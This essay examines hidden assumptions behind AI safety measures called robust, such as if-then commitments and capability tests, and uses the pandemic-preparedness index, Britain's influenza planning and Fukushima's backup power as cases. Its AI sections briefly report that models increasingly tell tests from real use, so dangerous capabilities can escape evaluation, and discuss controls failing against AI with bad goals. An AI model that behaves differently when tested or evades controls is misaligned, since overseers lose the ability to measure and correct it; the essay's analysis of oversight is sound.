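# Hidden assumptions behind AI safety measures that are called robust

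## What it means to call a safety measure robust

People who work on AI risk often recommend a measure by calling it robust. They mean that it should help whatever form the risk takes, whether AI improves slowly or suddenly, and whether the harm comes from a criminal, a careless company or a system that escapes its operators' control. The word is appealing because forecasts of AI differ so widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, in the 2030s. Some heads of AI companies expected it within one to four years. A large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for a somewhat stricter milestone. A law that takes three years to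 pass could be comfortably early or much too late, depending on which forecast is right.

A safety measure that helps in every case would let people act without first agreeing on which case will occur. But many measures called robust work only under conditions that their advocates leave unstated, such as AI improving in small steps or governments doing what the measure requires of them. When such a condition fails, the measure may not help, and it may even do harm.

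### The measure, the scenarios and the standard

Decision analysts define robustness more strictly. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of calculating it for water supply and flood protection. Each requires a set of options, a set of plausible future conditions (scenarios) and a measure of performance. In the paper's notation, an option *x* has a performance *f*(*x*, *s*) in each scenario *s*, and its robustness *R*(*x*, *S*) summarises those performances over the whole set of scenarios *S*.

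To call an AI safety measure robust is to claim that it helps, by some standard of success, across a stated range of scenarios. A scenario is one possible course of events, described by the assumptions that hold in it. A complete robustness claim would be that if the law requires an independent team to test every new model for hacking ability before release, at least nine in ten dangerous models will never reach the public, whether AI improves slowly or in jumps.

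The claim becomes ambiguous if any of these parts is left out. Without the measure, "auditing" might mean a questionnaire that the company fills in about itself. Without the scenarios, a listener may think the claim covers a model that does its damage inside the company before anyone considers releasing it, when the audit would come too late. Without the nine-in-ten threshold, catching one dangerous model in a decade would count as success.

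McPhail and colleagues point out that different standards of robustness can rank the same options differently. A cautious planner might pick the option with the least bad worst case. Another might minimise regret, the gap between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best available option would have achieved there. A third might pick the option that meets some minimum in the most scenarios. So two people can agree on all the facts about a measure and still disagree about whether it is robust.

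Most of the trouble, though, starts with the scenarios, because people leave out whatever they take for granted. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar sets out a method for finding the weak points of a finished plan, and its terms are useful here. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change to the plan. It is vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it within the period the plan covers. It is hidden (Dewar's word is "implicit") if the plan needs it to work but does not state it. Dewar's example is a dinner date at a restaurant with a seafood menu, planned by someone who never asks whether the guest eats seafood. That assumption is load-bearing, vulnerable and hidden, and one question would have settled it. The assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow is also hidden, but it is not vulnerable, so planners don't need to worry about it.

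### How developers test models, and what they promise

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test a model before release mainly by measuring what it can do, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Shevlane and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguished tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or manipulation, from tests of whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. Capability tests include question sets and practical exercises. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and in uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Since nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, testers mostly set easier tasks and infer that a model that fails those would also fail the harder one.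 This inference holds only if testers have drawn out the model's best performance, which is getting harder to know. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

An if-then commitment ties such tests to action. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability, and to delay the model if they are not. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked companies for "if-then" commitments, and a 2024 primer by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment brought the term into wider use. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a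 chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that determined users could not extract that help, and would have to store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that could not do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggests acting when a model comes near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

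The case for these commitments is a robustness claim, and a good one within limits. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that requirements tied to capabilities tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows, so people can support them without agreeing on dates. Karnofsky presents the same point as a bargain: people who expect danger soon get safeguards soon, while people who expect it late, or not at all, have to accept little beyond the tests. Karnofsky adds that strong security for model weights would probably be "robustly useful", even against risks that nobody has thought of yet, because so many different threats call for it. But the scenarios in the bargain differ only in when, if ever, the danger arrives. They leave out tests that miss a dangerous capability and competitors who made no commitment, and Karnofsky concedes both problems in the primer.

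If-then commitments have a mixed record so far. OpenAI's worked as designed in April 2026, when the company put its model GPT-5.5 in the "High" category of its safety framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the deployment safeguards, Trusted Access programme and published account of the results that followed. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a hacking exercise in six attempts out of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed the same exercise in two out of ten. Anthropic had no threshold for cyber capability, so no threshold commitment took effect and any precautions the company took with the model were voluntary.

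Developers can also rewrite their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes one company that had said it would not release a model in its "high" risk category. The company later revised its framework to allow deployment once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It listed the change openly, and the new rule is not absurd, but it is a weaker promise. Anyone who had planned around the old rule was relying on the company to keep it.

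### Three published claims

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually as electricity did, define a robust policy as one that should "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. They propose resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their "no regret" policies, which should help regardless of the future of AI, include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. They reason that many defences act at a later stage than AI does. Restrictions on dangerous biological materials, for example, hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

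Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, which a single leak of model weights or a cheaper training method could undo. The contrast is persuasive on that point, but resilience requires a lot from governments, as they concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies, build the warning systems and get information to the people who run the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US federal government is not well known for competence at these tasks, and they reasonably take this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking. It also means that a measure that helps "regardless of the future of AI" can still depend on how well the government works.

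In November 2025 the same two writers published a joint statement in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI systems taking over AI research and progress then accelerating sharply. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, describes many actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Both groups want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build up expertise. Both oppose letting current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, that tests often miss failures to do so, and that rapid progress in secret would defeat any oversight.

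When people whose forecasts clash this badly agree on a measure, their agreement is evidence that the measure does not depend on any one forecast. But both camps expected progress to be continuous and thought AI that could match top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, so their agreement is not evidence that the measure would work if AI made a sudden jump next year. Both camps also want controls that work even if AI systems have bad goals, but *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping. Agreement also did not lead to action. Half a year later, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal measures even on transparency and auditing, on which the camps agreed.

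The third claim comes from the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues call some investments "robust-across-scenarios": expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. These should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technique, because they build the capacity to assess whatever is developed and don't depend on a particular design. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders forecast, many of the preparations may not be ready in time. For that case, they advise starting at once and favouring whatever can be done quickly. This is sensible, but a forum that takes five years to set up would then not be robust in the sense claimed.

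### Six assumptions

The same few conditions keep turning up under these claims and others like them.

1. Gradual growth: AI capabilities increase in steps small enough for testing and safeguards to keep pace.
2. Clear danger signals: a dangerous capability shows itself in tests or minor incidents before it does great harm, and the people in charge can tell what they are looking at.
3. Few actors: a small number of companies or suppliers matter, so rules that bind them cover nearly all of the risk.
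4. Working institutions: companies, regulators and legislatures carry out the tasks that the plan gives them, on time and under commercial or political pressure.
5. Human-speed response: people have time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it.
6. Trustworthy overseers: whoever holds the power to monitor AI systems or shut them down uses it for that purpose and no other.

Each of these assumptions is reasonable, and has held often enough in other fields that planners stop mentioning it, which is how it becomes hidden. The assumptions can fail separately. For example, an if-then commitment with a low enough threshold might survive very fast progress but still achieve nothing because the test gave no clear signal.

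### Collapse and reversal

Suppose a household buys a smoke alarm, which helps only if its battery works. One night a fire starts in the kitchen and the battery is dead. The household is in the same position as if it had no alarm, except that it has lost the price of one. This is an example of collapse, in which an assumption fails, the benefit falls to about zero, and the only loss is what was spent on the measure.

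Now suppose the family felt so well protected by the alarm that they threw out their fire extinguisher. If the battery dies and a fire starts, they are worse off than if they had never bought the alarm. This is called reversal, where the measure does active harm when the assumption fails. The device and the fault are the same in both houses, but this family gave up their extinguisher because they trusted the alarm.

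Narayanan and Kapoor's "at least not harmful" standard allows a measure to fail but not to cause harm, and they apply it to their own proposals. Separately from their "no regret" policies, they list a group that includes encouraging the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If AI develops as they expect, open release spreads the means of defence widely. If someone builds a superintelligent system instead, open release might make that system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend such policies, and tell governments to be ready to change course. They also criticise nonproliferation, arguing that a government that relies on keeping AI scarce will neglect its other defences, so the damage will be greater once the scarcity ends.

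## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19

Public health planners have long made robustness claims too. They argue that a country with good laboratories, trained outbreak investigators and rehearsed emergency plans should do better in an epidemic whichever disease causes it, so a government can invest in these things without knowing what is coming. RAND's reviewers make much the same case for AI expertise. In October 2019, researchers published scores for 195 countries on this kind of preparation. At the end of December, doctors in Wuhan, China, found a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

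### The Global Health Security Index

*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored each country out of 100 on its ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security led the project, and the Economist Intelligence Unit collected the data. They drew up 140 questions in six categories, with advice from 21 experts in 13 countries. Five categories concern health security: preventing dangerous germs from emerging or escaping, detecting outbreaks, responding quickly, treating the sick, and keeping international commitments. The sixth, the risk environment, covers wider conditions such as political stability and how well the government works.

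The researchers answered every question from public sources, such as laws, official plans and reports to international bodies, because they wanted countries to be able to see each other's gaps. They also sent their data to 195 embassies and other national offices for checking, and 16 countries replied. Several questions were about whether a country had tested a capacity in an exercise or a real outbreak. But a reader abroad cannot easily tell from a published plan whether the staff meant to carry it out have ever seen it.

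The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The US led four of the six categories, and the UK led rapid response with 91.9, twelve points ahead of any other country. Both ranked lower on risk environment, where the US was joint 19th and the UK 26th. New Zealand was joint 35th overall and 107th for detection. The average score was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. They also warned that knowing the risks would not be enough without the political will to act.

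### Did the scores predict deaths?

The first comparisons of countries' index scores with their COVID-19 results reflected badly on the index. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as of 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on reported cases per million people, reported deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients recorded as recovered, then averaged the four ranks. On this average, New Zealand came first, the US 32nd and the UK 35th. Countries that the index rated highly tended to do worse (a rank correlation of −0.41).

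This was a crude measure, because the recovery rate came out at 124 per cent for New Zealand and 0.45 per cent for the UK, figures that can only reflect how the two countries kept their records. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used a simpler outcome, reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. They found a weak correlation of 0.31, again in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

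The result depended heavily on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. Comparisons made in spring 2020 probably reflected, in part, which countries the virus had reached first.

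Reported deaths have two further faults as a measure of performance. A country that tests few people and keeps poor death records will report few COVID-19 deaths, however many people die. COVID-19 also kills mainly the old, so a rich country with an ageing population will lose more people than a young country that handles the disease equally well. Both faults make high-scoring countries seem to have performed worse than they did.

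Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They began with excess deaths, the number of people who died in 2020 and 2021 beyond what would be normal, whatever doctors wrote on the death certificates. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have suffered if its people had died of COVID-19 at the same rates as Americans of the same age:

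ratio = *D* / Σ(*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

Here *D* is the country's excess deaths, *u*ᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the country's population in that age group. If American rates would have produced 10,000 deaths and a country had 5,000, its ratio is 0.5.

Before the age adjustment, the index was almost unrelated to excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11). After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to lose fewer people than their age structure would predict. This relationship remained after adjusting for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections one at a time. At 300 days after each country's first case, higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths, although the difference could easily be due to chance. After correcting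 for missing data, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths, but this could also be due to chance. With age corrected as well, each additional 10 per cent on the index was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, with a plausible range from no difference to nearly 20 per cent fewer.

The adjusted comparison is sounder because it compares countries by how many people died and adjusts for differences in their populations, but its result depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues took their excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship between index scores and deaths disappeared. The three sources differ most for poor countries with weak records. In countries with low index scores, the institute's estimates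 are generally two to three times the WHO's. Whether the index predicted deaths therefore depends heavily on how many people died in countries that recorded deaths poorly.

Ledesma and colleagues have a reasonable argument for their choice, because the other two sources seem to rely more on reported deaths, and a study of bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as were officially reported. But the institute had to fill gaps with a statistical model. If that model draws on the same country features that the index scores, part of the correlation comes from the model itself. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, who co-wrote the paper, had also led the work on the index. The main analysis used the 2021 edition, which, according to the GHS Index website, added or revised questions on topics such as scaling up tests for new diseases. Hindsight does not seem to explain the result, though,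 since the 2019 edition gave nearly identical figures.

The early studies don't show that preparation was useless, and the later ones make it fairly likely that preparation saved lives on average. But the United States, which ranked first for preparedness, had only the 41st lowest adjusted death ratio among 57 high-income countries, where death records are mostly good.

### The British influenza plan

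The UK's second place matched its reputation in 2019, when people in Britain and abroad widely believed it was among the world's best-prepared countries. That belief was false, and false reassurance can itself do harm. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The mistake began with the choice of scenarios. UK officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each kind of danger, but two for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, one was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The other was a new infectious disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based it on SARS, a coronavirus that caused about 8,100 known cases worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and did not spread widely among people without symptoms. COVID-19 was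 also a new disease, but it spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023 the official UK death toll was over 225,000.

In 2013 an expert committee advising the government said that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge but that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The health department nonetheless used SARS as its only model and estimated 200 deaths. Everyone who planned from that figure came to assume that only influenza could cause a pandemic. Their plans depended on this assumption, which was vulnerable because two new coronaviruses had infected people since 2002.

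Even the plan for a small outbreak may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce one. Hallett found only interim plans by two health agencies, one marked for internal use. Researchers who score countries from published documents can do little to check such a claim.

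Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach when she gave evidence to the inquiry. She argued that nobody can plan for everything, so it is sensible to build capabilities and adapt them quickly, and that the secretariat lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. Her point about limited resources is fair, but planners use their scenarios to decide which capabilities to build, and neither British scenario required testing and tracing on a national scale. Adding one scenario, a new virus that spreads like influenza, would have revealed that need.

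The choice of disease rested on a second assumption, that nobody could do much to stop a pandemic from spreading. Hallett found that planners treated the illness and deaths as inevitable and prepared to cope with them. They did not consider suppressing the disease, and they built no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could be scaled up for a pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011. On 23 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home, a step that had been unimaginable until then.

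It is therefore slightly generous to say that the government planned for "the wrong pandemic". The planners had not asked whether the government could prevent some of the deaths in a pandemic, and that question would still have been reasonable if an influenza virus had killed 820,000 people.

### What Exercise Cygnus tested

Britain rehearsed its plan in Exercise Cygnus, which ran for three days in October 2016 and had more than 950 participants from central government, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) is the official report. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and might kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived. Officials divide the response to influenza into five phases (detection, assessment, treatment, escalation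 and recovery), and Cygnus covered only treatment and escalation.

The exercise was demanding within those limits, and Public Health England's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some organisations had plans missing, or plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. Participants had no evidence for their assumptions about how the public would react, even when they discussed mass burials.

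Cygnus showed that the plan would struggle even if all the plan's assumptions held, but it could not test the assumptions on which the organisers had built the exercise. The scenario assumed that the disease was influenza, that a vaccine was on its way, and that the early weeks in which a country might contain an outbreak were over. Public Health England's description of the two phases mentions measures to disrupt transmission, but none of the four main lessons was about testing, tracing or isolation.

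The follow-up to the exercise was slow in at least one important respect. According to *Annex A*, the UK government's note on the exercise, ministers accepted all 22 recommendations, acted on them and used the resulting plans in the response to COVID-19. But the first of the main lessons was that the country needed one document setting out who does what in a pandemic. Under a government paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), this document had to wait until all four nations of the UK had agreed an update to the 2011 strategy. The 2011 strategy was out of date but still in force when COVID-19 arrived.

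Officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak. A briefing by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, refers to Exercise Alice, a Public Health England exercise on MERS, a coronavirus that emerged in Saudi Arabia in 2012. The report on Alice is dated February 2016, but an NHS doctor obtained it only in October 2021, through a freedom of information request. For more than five years, outsiders had no good way to ask what had come of it.

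### Unused capacity and political decisions

Planning for the wrong disease explains much less about the United States. It had the highest detection score in the world, 98.2 out of 100, and it did have the laboratories. Ledesma and colleagues blame early official rules that delayed the use of diagnostic equipment, differences in controls between states, and mixed messages from officials to the public. More laboratories would not have fixed these problems. The index measured what the country had, with the hidden assumption that its institutions would let people use it.

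A government can remove a bad rule in advance, but political judgement in a crisis is harder to prepare and to score. Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, not meant to forecast how a country would respond. Still, the category closest to politics, risk environment, had the strongest correlation with the adjusted death ratio, at −0.59, against −0.39 for the index as a whole. It was also the only category in which higher scores were still associated with fewer deaths when the researchers used the other two sources of death estimates. Within it, the measure of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60. In 2019, 18 countries scored higher than the United States for risk environment.

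New Zealand is the usual example on the other side. Ledesma and colleagues credit its success to strong leadership, close coordination between institutions and clear communication, and praise Australia and Iceland for similar reasons. All three are island countries, which makes it easier to keep a virus out, and the analysis did not adjust for that. Good decisions probably mattered, but we cannot tell how much from these three countries.

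In Britain, political failures began years before the virus. Hallett found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, while advisers had too little freedom to dissent. Preparing for an event that may never happen also competes with problems that voters can already see. An index can record that a country has a pandemic strategy much more easily than it can record whether any minister has asked what the strategy is for.

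### Which preparations kept their value

The preparations that lasted mostly did not depend on a particular disease. After adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found fewer deaths in countries with better immunisation, laboratories able to detect priority diseases, systems for investigating cases, hospital and clinic capacity, and good communications networks. Most of these links are suggestive at best. They tested 57 measures with a strict cut-off to allow for chance, and only one capacity specific to health security clearly met it, which was having agreements with neighbouring countries on emergencies. They found no clear link between exercises and deaths, which is consistent with the Cygnus report.

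Britain's 2011 strategy came close to what the first section called collapse, because its benefit largely disappeared when the disease was not influenza. Some other preparations did not depend on which virus caused the pandemic. Public Health England judged that the country's command structures gave a sound basis for responding to a pandemic. Cygnus participants had also listed, for their scenario, laws that a government might need to relax to keep hospitals and other essential services running, and Public Health England expected that officials could quickly adapt such legislation to a real emergency.

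Hallett similarly recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and commissioning more "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and can quickly adapt to a new outbreak.

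## Backup power at Fukushima Daiichi

Nuclear engineers expect parts of a plant to fail, so they install spares. They call this approach defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a plant stays safe even if some of them fail. The Fukushima Daiichi power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them within minutes. The fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

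### Why a reactor needs power after it stops

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods stop the reaction almost at once, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat, so water has to carry it away. Otherwise the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape.

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the 2015 report of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how the plant was meant to remove this heat. In Units 2 to 6, steam from the reactor could drive a pump that returned water to the reactor for at least four hours. Unit 1, an earlier design, had an isolation condenser, in which steam condensed in tubes running through a tank of cold water and flowed back into the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. Neither system needed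 an electric pump, but operators needed battery power to control both. Both systems were temporary measures, because electric pumps eventually had to carry the heat to the sea.

The electricity could come from three places. The first was the national grid. If that failed, each reactor had two diesel generators, and Unit 6 had a third. If those failed too, batteries could run the instruments and valves for eight hours. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had also linked the reactors in pairs, so that each could draw power from the other.

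### The earthquake and the flood

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while the other three were already shut down for maintenance. The shaking damaged power lines and substations, and by 14:48 the plant had lost grid power. The diesel generators started automatically, as intended, and restored power to all six units. The ground under most of the reactors had shaken harder than the designers had allowed for, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had notably damaged safety equipment.

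The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It was 4 to 5 m high, and the seawalls, which could stop a tsunami of up to 5.5 m, held it back. The second wave came about ten minutes later. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety*, a 2014 report by the US National Research Council, puts its height at about 13 m. The IAEA gives 14 to 15 m, measured where the water reached furthest inland. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above the sea, and TEPCO (2011) reported water between 1.5 and 5.5 m deep around them.

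The wave wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied seawater to cool most of the generators, so those generators could not have kept running even if they had stayed dry. Water also poured into the buildings through doors, ventilation openings, hatches and the gaps around pipes and cables. In the basements it reached generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes current. Units 1 to 5 lost all mains and generator power. Over the next 10 to 15 minutes, Units 1, 2 and 4 lost battery power as well.

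The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level in the reactors or tell whether any cooling system was running. Just before the wave, the Unit 1 operators had closed a valve to pause the isolation condenser, as their procedures required when the reactor cooled too quickly. When some indicator lamps came back at 18:18, they tried to open the valve, but the condenser did not work. The IAEA infers that other valves, inside the steel vessel around the reactor, had shut, as they were designed to do if control power failed. If so, this was a small case of reversal, in which a safety feature cut off the cooling because the batteries had failed.

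The remaining option was to pump in water with fire engines. The engines could only pump against a pressure below 8 bar, and Unit 1 was at about 70 bar. To lower the pressure, the operators had to open relief valves, which needed control power and compressed air that they no longer had. By the time the pressure fell enough for steady pumping, the core was severely damaged.

Unit 3 kept its batteries, and its operators made them last by switching off equipment they could spare. The unit did not lose its emergency water supply until the morning of 13 March, but outside power did not return until 26 March. According to the IAEA, the planners had assumed that a plant would never be without all power for more than a short time. Even the batteries that stayed dry were therefore adequate only if power returned soon.

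### Thirteen generators and one flood height

Two generators per reactor are a good defence against mechanical breakdown. A blocked fuel line in one doesn't affect the other, which will probably still start. But most of the generators for Units 1 to 5 stood in basements, about 2 m above sea level, and worked only if the water stayed out. A third generator in the same basement would have flooded with the other two.

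The flooding at Fukushima led to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once. The generators, switchgear and batteries all relied on the same assumption about how high the sea could rise. Multiplying the generators' separate chances of breaking down would have given a misleadingly tiny estimate of the risk of losing them all.

The grid and generator failures were also linked. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had cut the power lines, so the flood came just when the plant depended on its diesel generators. A planner who checked the plant against a grid failure and a flood separately could have found both survivable. The IAEA notes that the designers had not considered extreme natural hazards striking together and affecting several reactors. The earthquake also damaged roads and other infrastructure across the region, which delayed outside help.

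Investigators have disagreed about whether the tsunami disabled one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. The NAIIC, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, doubted that it had. Japan's new nuclear regulator, the NRA, later found that the system lost voltage at roughly the time water entered the turbine building, and concluded that flooding was the cause. If the earthquake had disabled the system, higher ground alone would not have protected it.

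### Unit 6, Onagawa and Fukushima Daini

Three of the 13 generators, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled, so they did not need the seawater pumps. All three seem to have come through the flood undamaged. But the switchgear for the generators at Units 2 and 4 was in a basement and got wet, so they could not deliver power. Unit 6's generator stood in a separate building on higher ground, where the water was less than 1.5 m deep, and its switchgear stayed dry.

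That generator kept running. Workers took nearly 16 and a half hours to bring its power to Unit 5 through the link between the paired reactors, and both reactors were safely cold by 20 March. They had been shut down before the earthquake and needed less cooling than Units 1 to 3, so one working generator would not necessarily have saved the others. Still, the link remained useful, as did the emergency centre, which TEPCO had opened in 2010 after an earthquake damaged another of its plants. The centre had its own backup power and stood about 35 m above the sea.

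The Onagawa plant, further north, was 80 km from the epicentre, while Fukushima Daiichi was 150 km away. Ryu and Meshkati (2014) compare the two because they operated under the same regulatory regime and fared so differently. The wave at Onagawa was also about 13 m high, but the main site, at 14.8 m, stayed above it. One of the five grid connections survived the earthquake. All three reactors reached cold shutdown within half a day of the tsunami, and inspectors from the IAEA (2012) found the plant's structures "remarkably undamaged".

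Onagawa was well designed, but its margin was small. The National Research Council notes that land near the plant sank by more than a metre during the earthquake, so the water may have come within a metre of the level of the main site. Water entered one basement, where it flooded cooling pumps and stopped two of the generators. Onagawa's engineers had also assumed a maximum flood height, but it was high enough for this wave, and they had other generators and a grid line in reserve.

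A third plant, Fukushima Daini, shows how much one surviving source of power can help. TEPCO also ran this plant, 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi. The wave there was about 9 m high and disabled most of the generators, but one grid line and the batteries survived, so operators could still monitor the reactors. Workers replaced damaged pump motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable. All four reactors had reached cold shutdown by 15 March.

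### What TEPCO knew about the height

The National Research Council lists the tsunami heights that TEPCO calculated for Fukushima Daiichi before the accident. The main ones are below, in metres above the local reference sea level.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
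| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m, with flooding up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation based on a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and seabed data | 6.1 m |

The original designers used the 1960 tsunami because it was the highest on record at a nearby port. They had no record of a large tsunami starting in the ocean trench off Fukushima, and planned as if none would. The engineers' society made the same assumption in 2002. But reactor designers generally ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. In its review of the accident, TEPCO put the useful record for that coast at about 400 years, so a tsunami could easily be missing from the record and still be common enough to matter.

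Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench. In 2008, TEPCO's staff used this assumption to calculate a tsunami height of 15.7 m. Managers looked at the cost of a seawall, tens of billions of yen, and questioned whether the calculation was reliable. In 2009 they asked the engineers' society to review it. The review was still under way on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, when TEPCO told the regulator that a tsunami might reach 10 m.

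Before the accident, Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. This is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because in the 2008 calculation a much smaller earthquake caused a flood about as high as the actual one.

### Ignored evidence or a hidden assumption?

One could object that nothing here was hidden, since the design height was in the plant's permit and TEPCO had a nearly correct estimate three years before the wave. The NAIIC concluded that the accident was man-made and that people could and should have prevented it. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), a chapter of an independent ten-year investigation, reports that criminal investigations and trials revealed how TEPCO's management put off tsunami measures. According to TEPCO's review, the motives included worry about cost and fear that admitting a danger would lead to long shutdowns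 or help people who were suing to close plants.

The objection is right about the height, which was in plain view, but it is less convincing about what depended on the height. Different people knew how uncertain the figure was and what relied on it. According to TEPCO, the staff who designed the equipment overlooked how quickly a flood above the design level could disable the cooling or the whole power supply. The staff who estimated tsunamis did not know how much their uncertainty mattered to the reactors, and the safety department did not realise that the society's method merely assumed that no tsunami would originate off Fukushima.

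TEPCO's response to a 1999 flood at the French nuclear plant of Le Blayais fits this account. Water got past the flood defences and caused a loss of power. TEPCO's staff studied why the defences had failed and concluded that the designs of Japanese plants allowed for the worst waves. They did not consider how easily a flood could disable every power source at once.

An auditor could look for hidden assumptions by listing what each piece of protective equipment needs to work, then checking for anything that appears on several lists. At Fukushima Daiichi, a dry basement would have been on most of them. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how likely a flood is, which is especially useful when experts disagree.

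If the failure came from ignoring evidence, the auditor also needs to see internal calculations and find out who received each warning and what they did about it. Someone must then have the power to order temporary protection while the experts argue. Japan's regulator took part in discussions of the new estimates but did not make TEPCO act promptly, and no rule required plants to reassess their hazards regularly.

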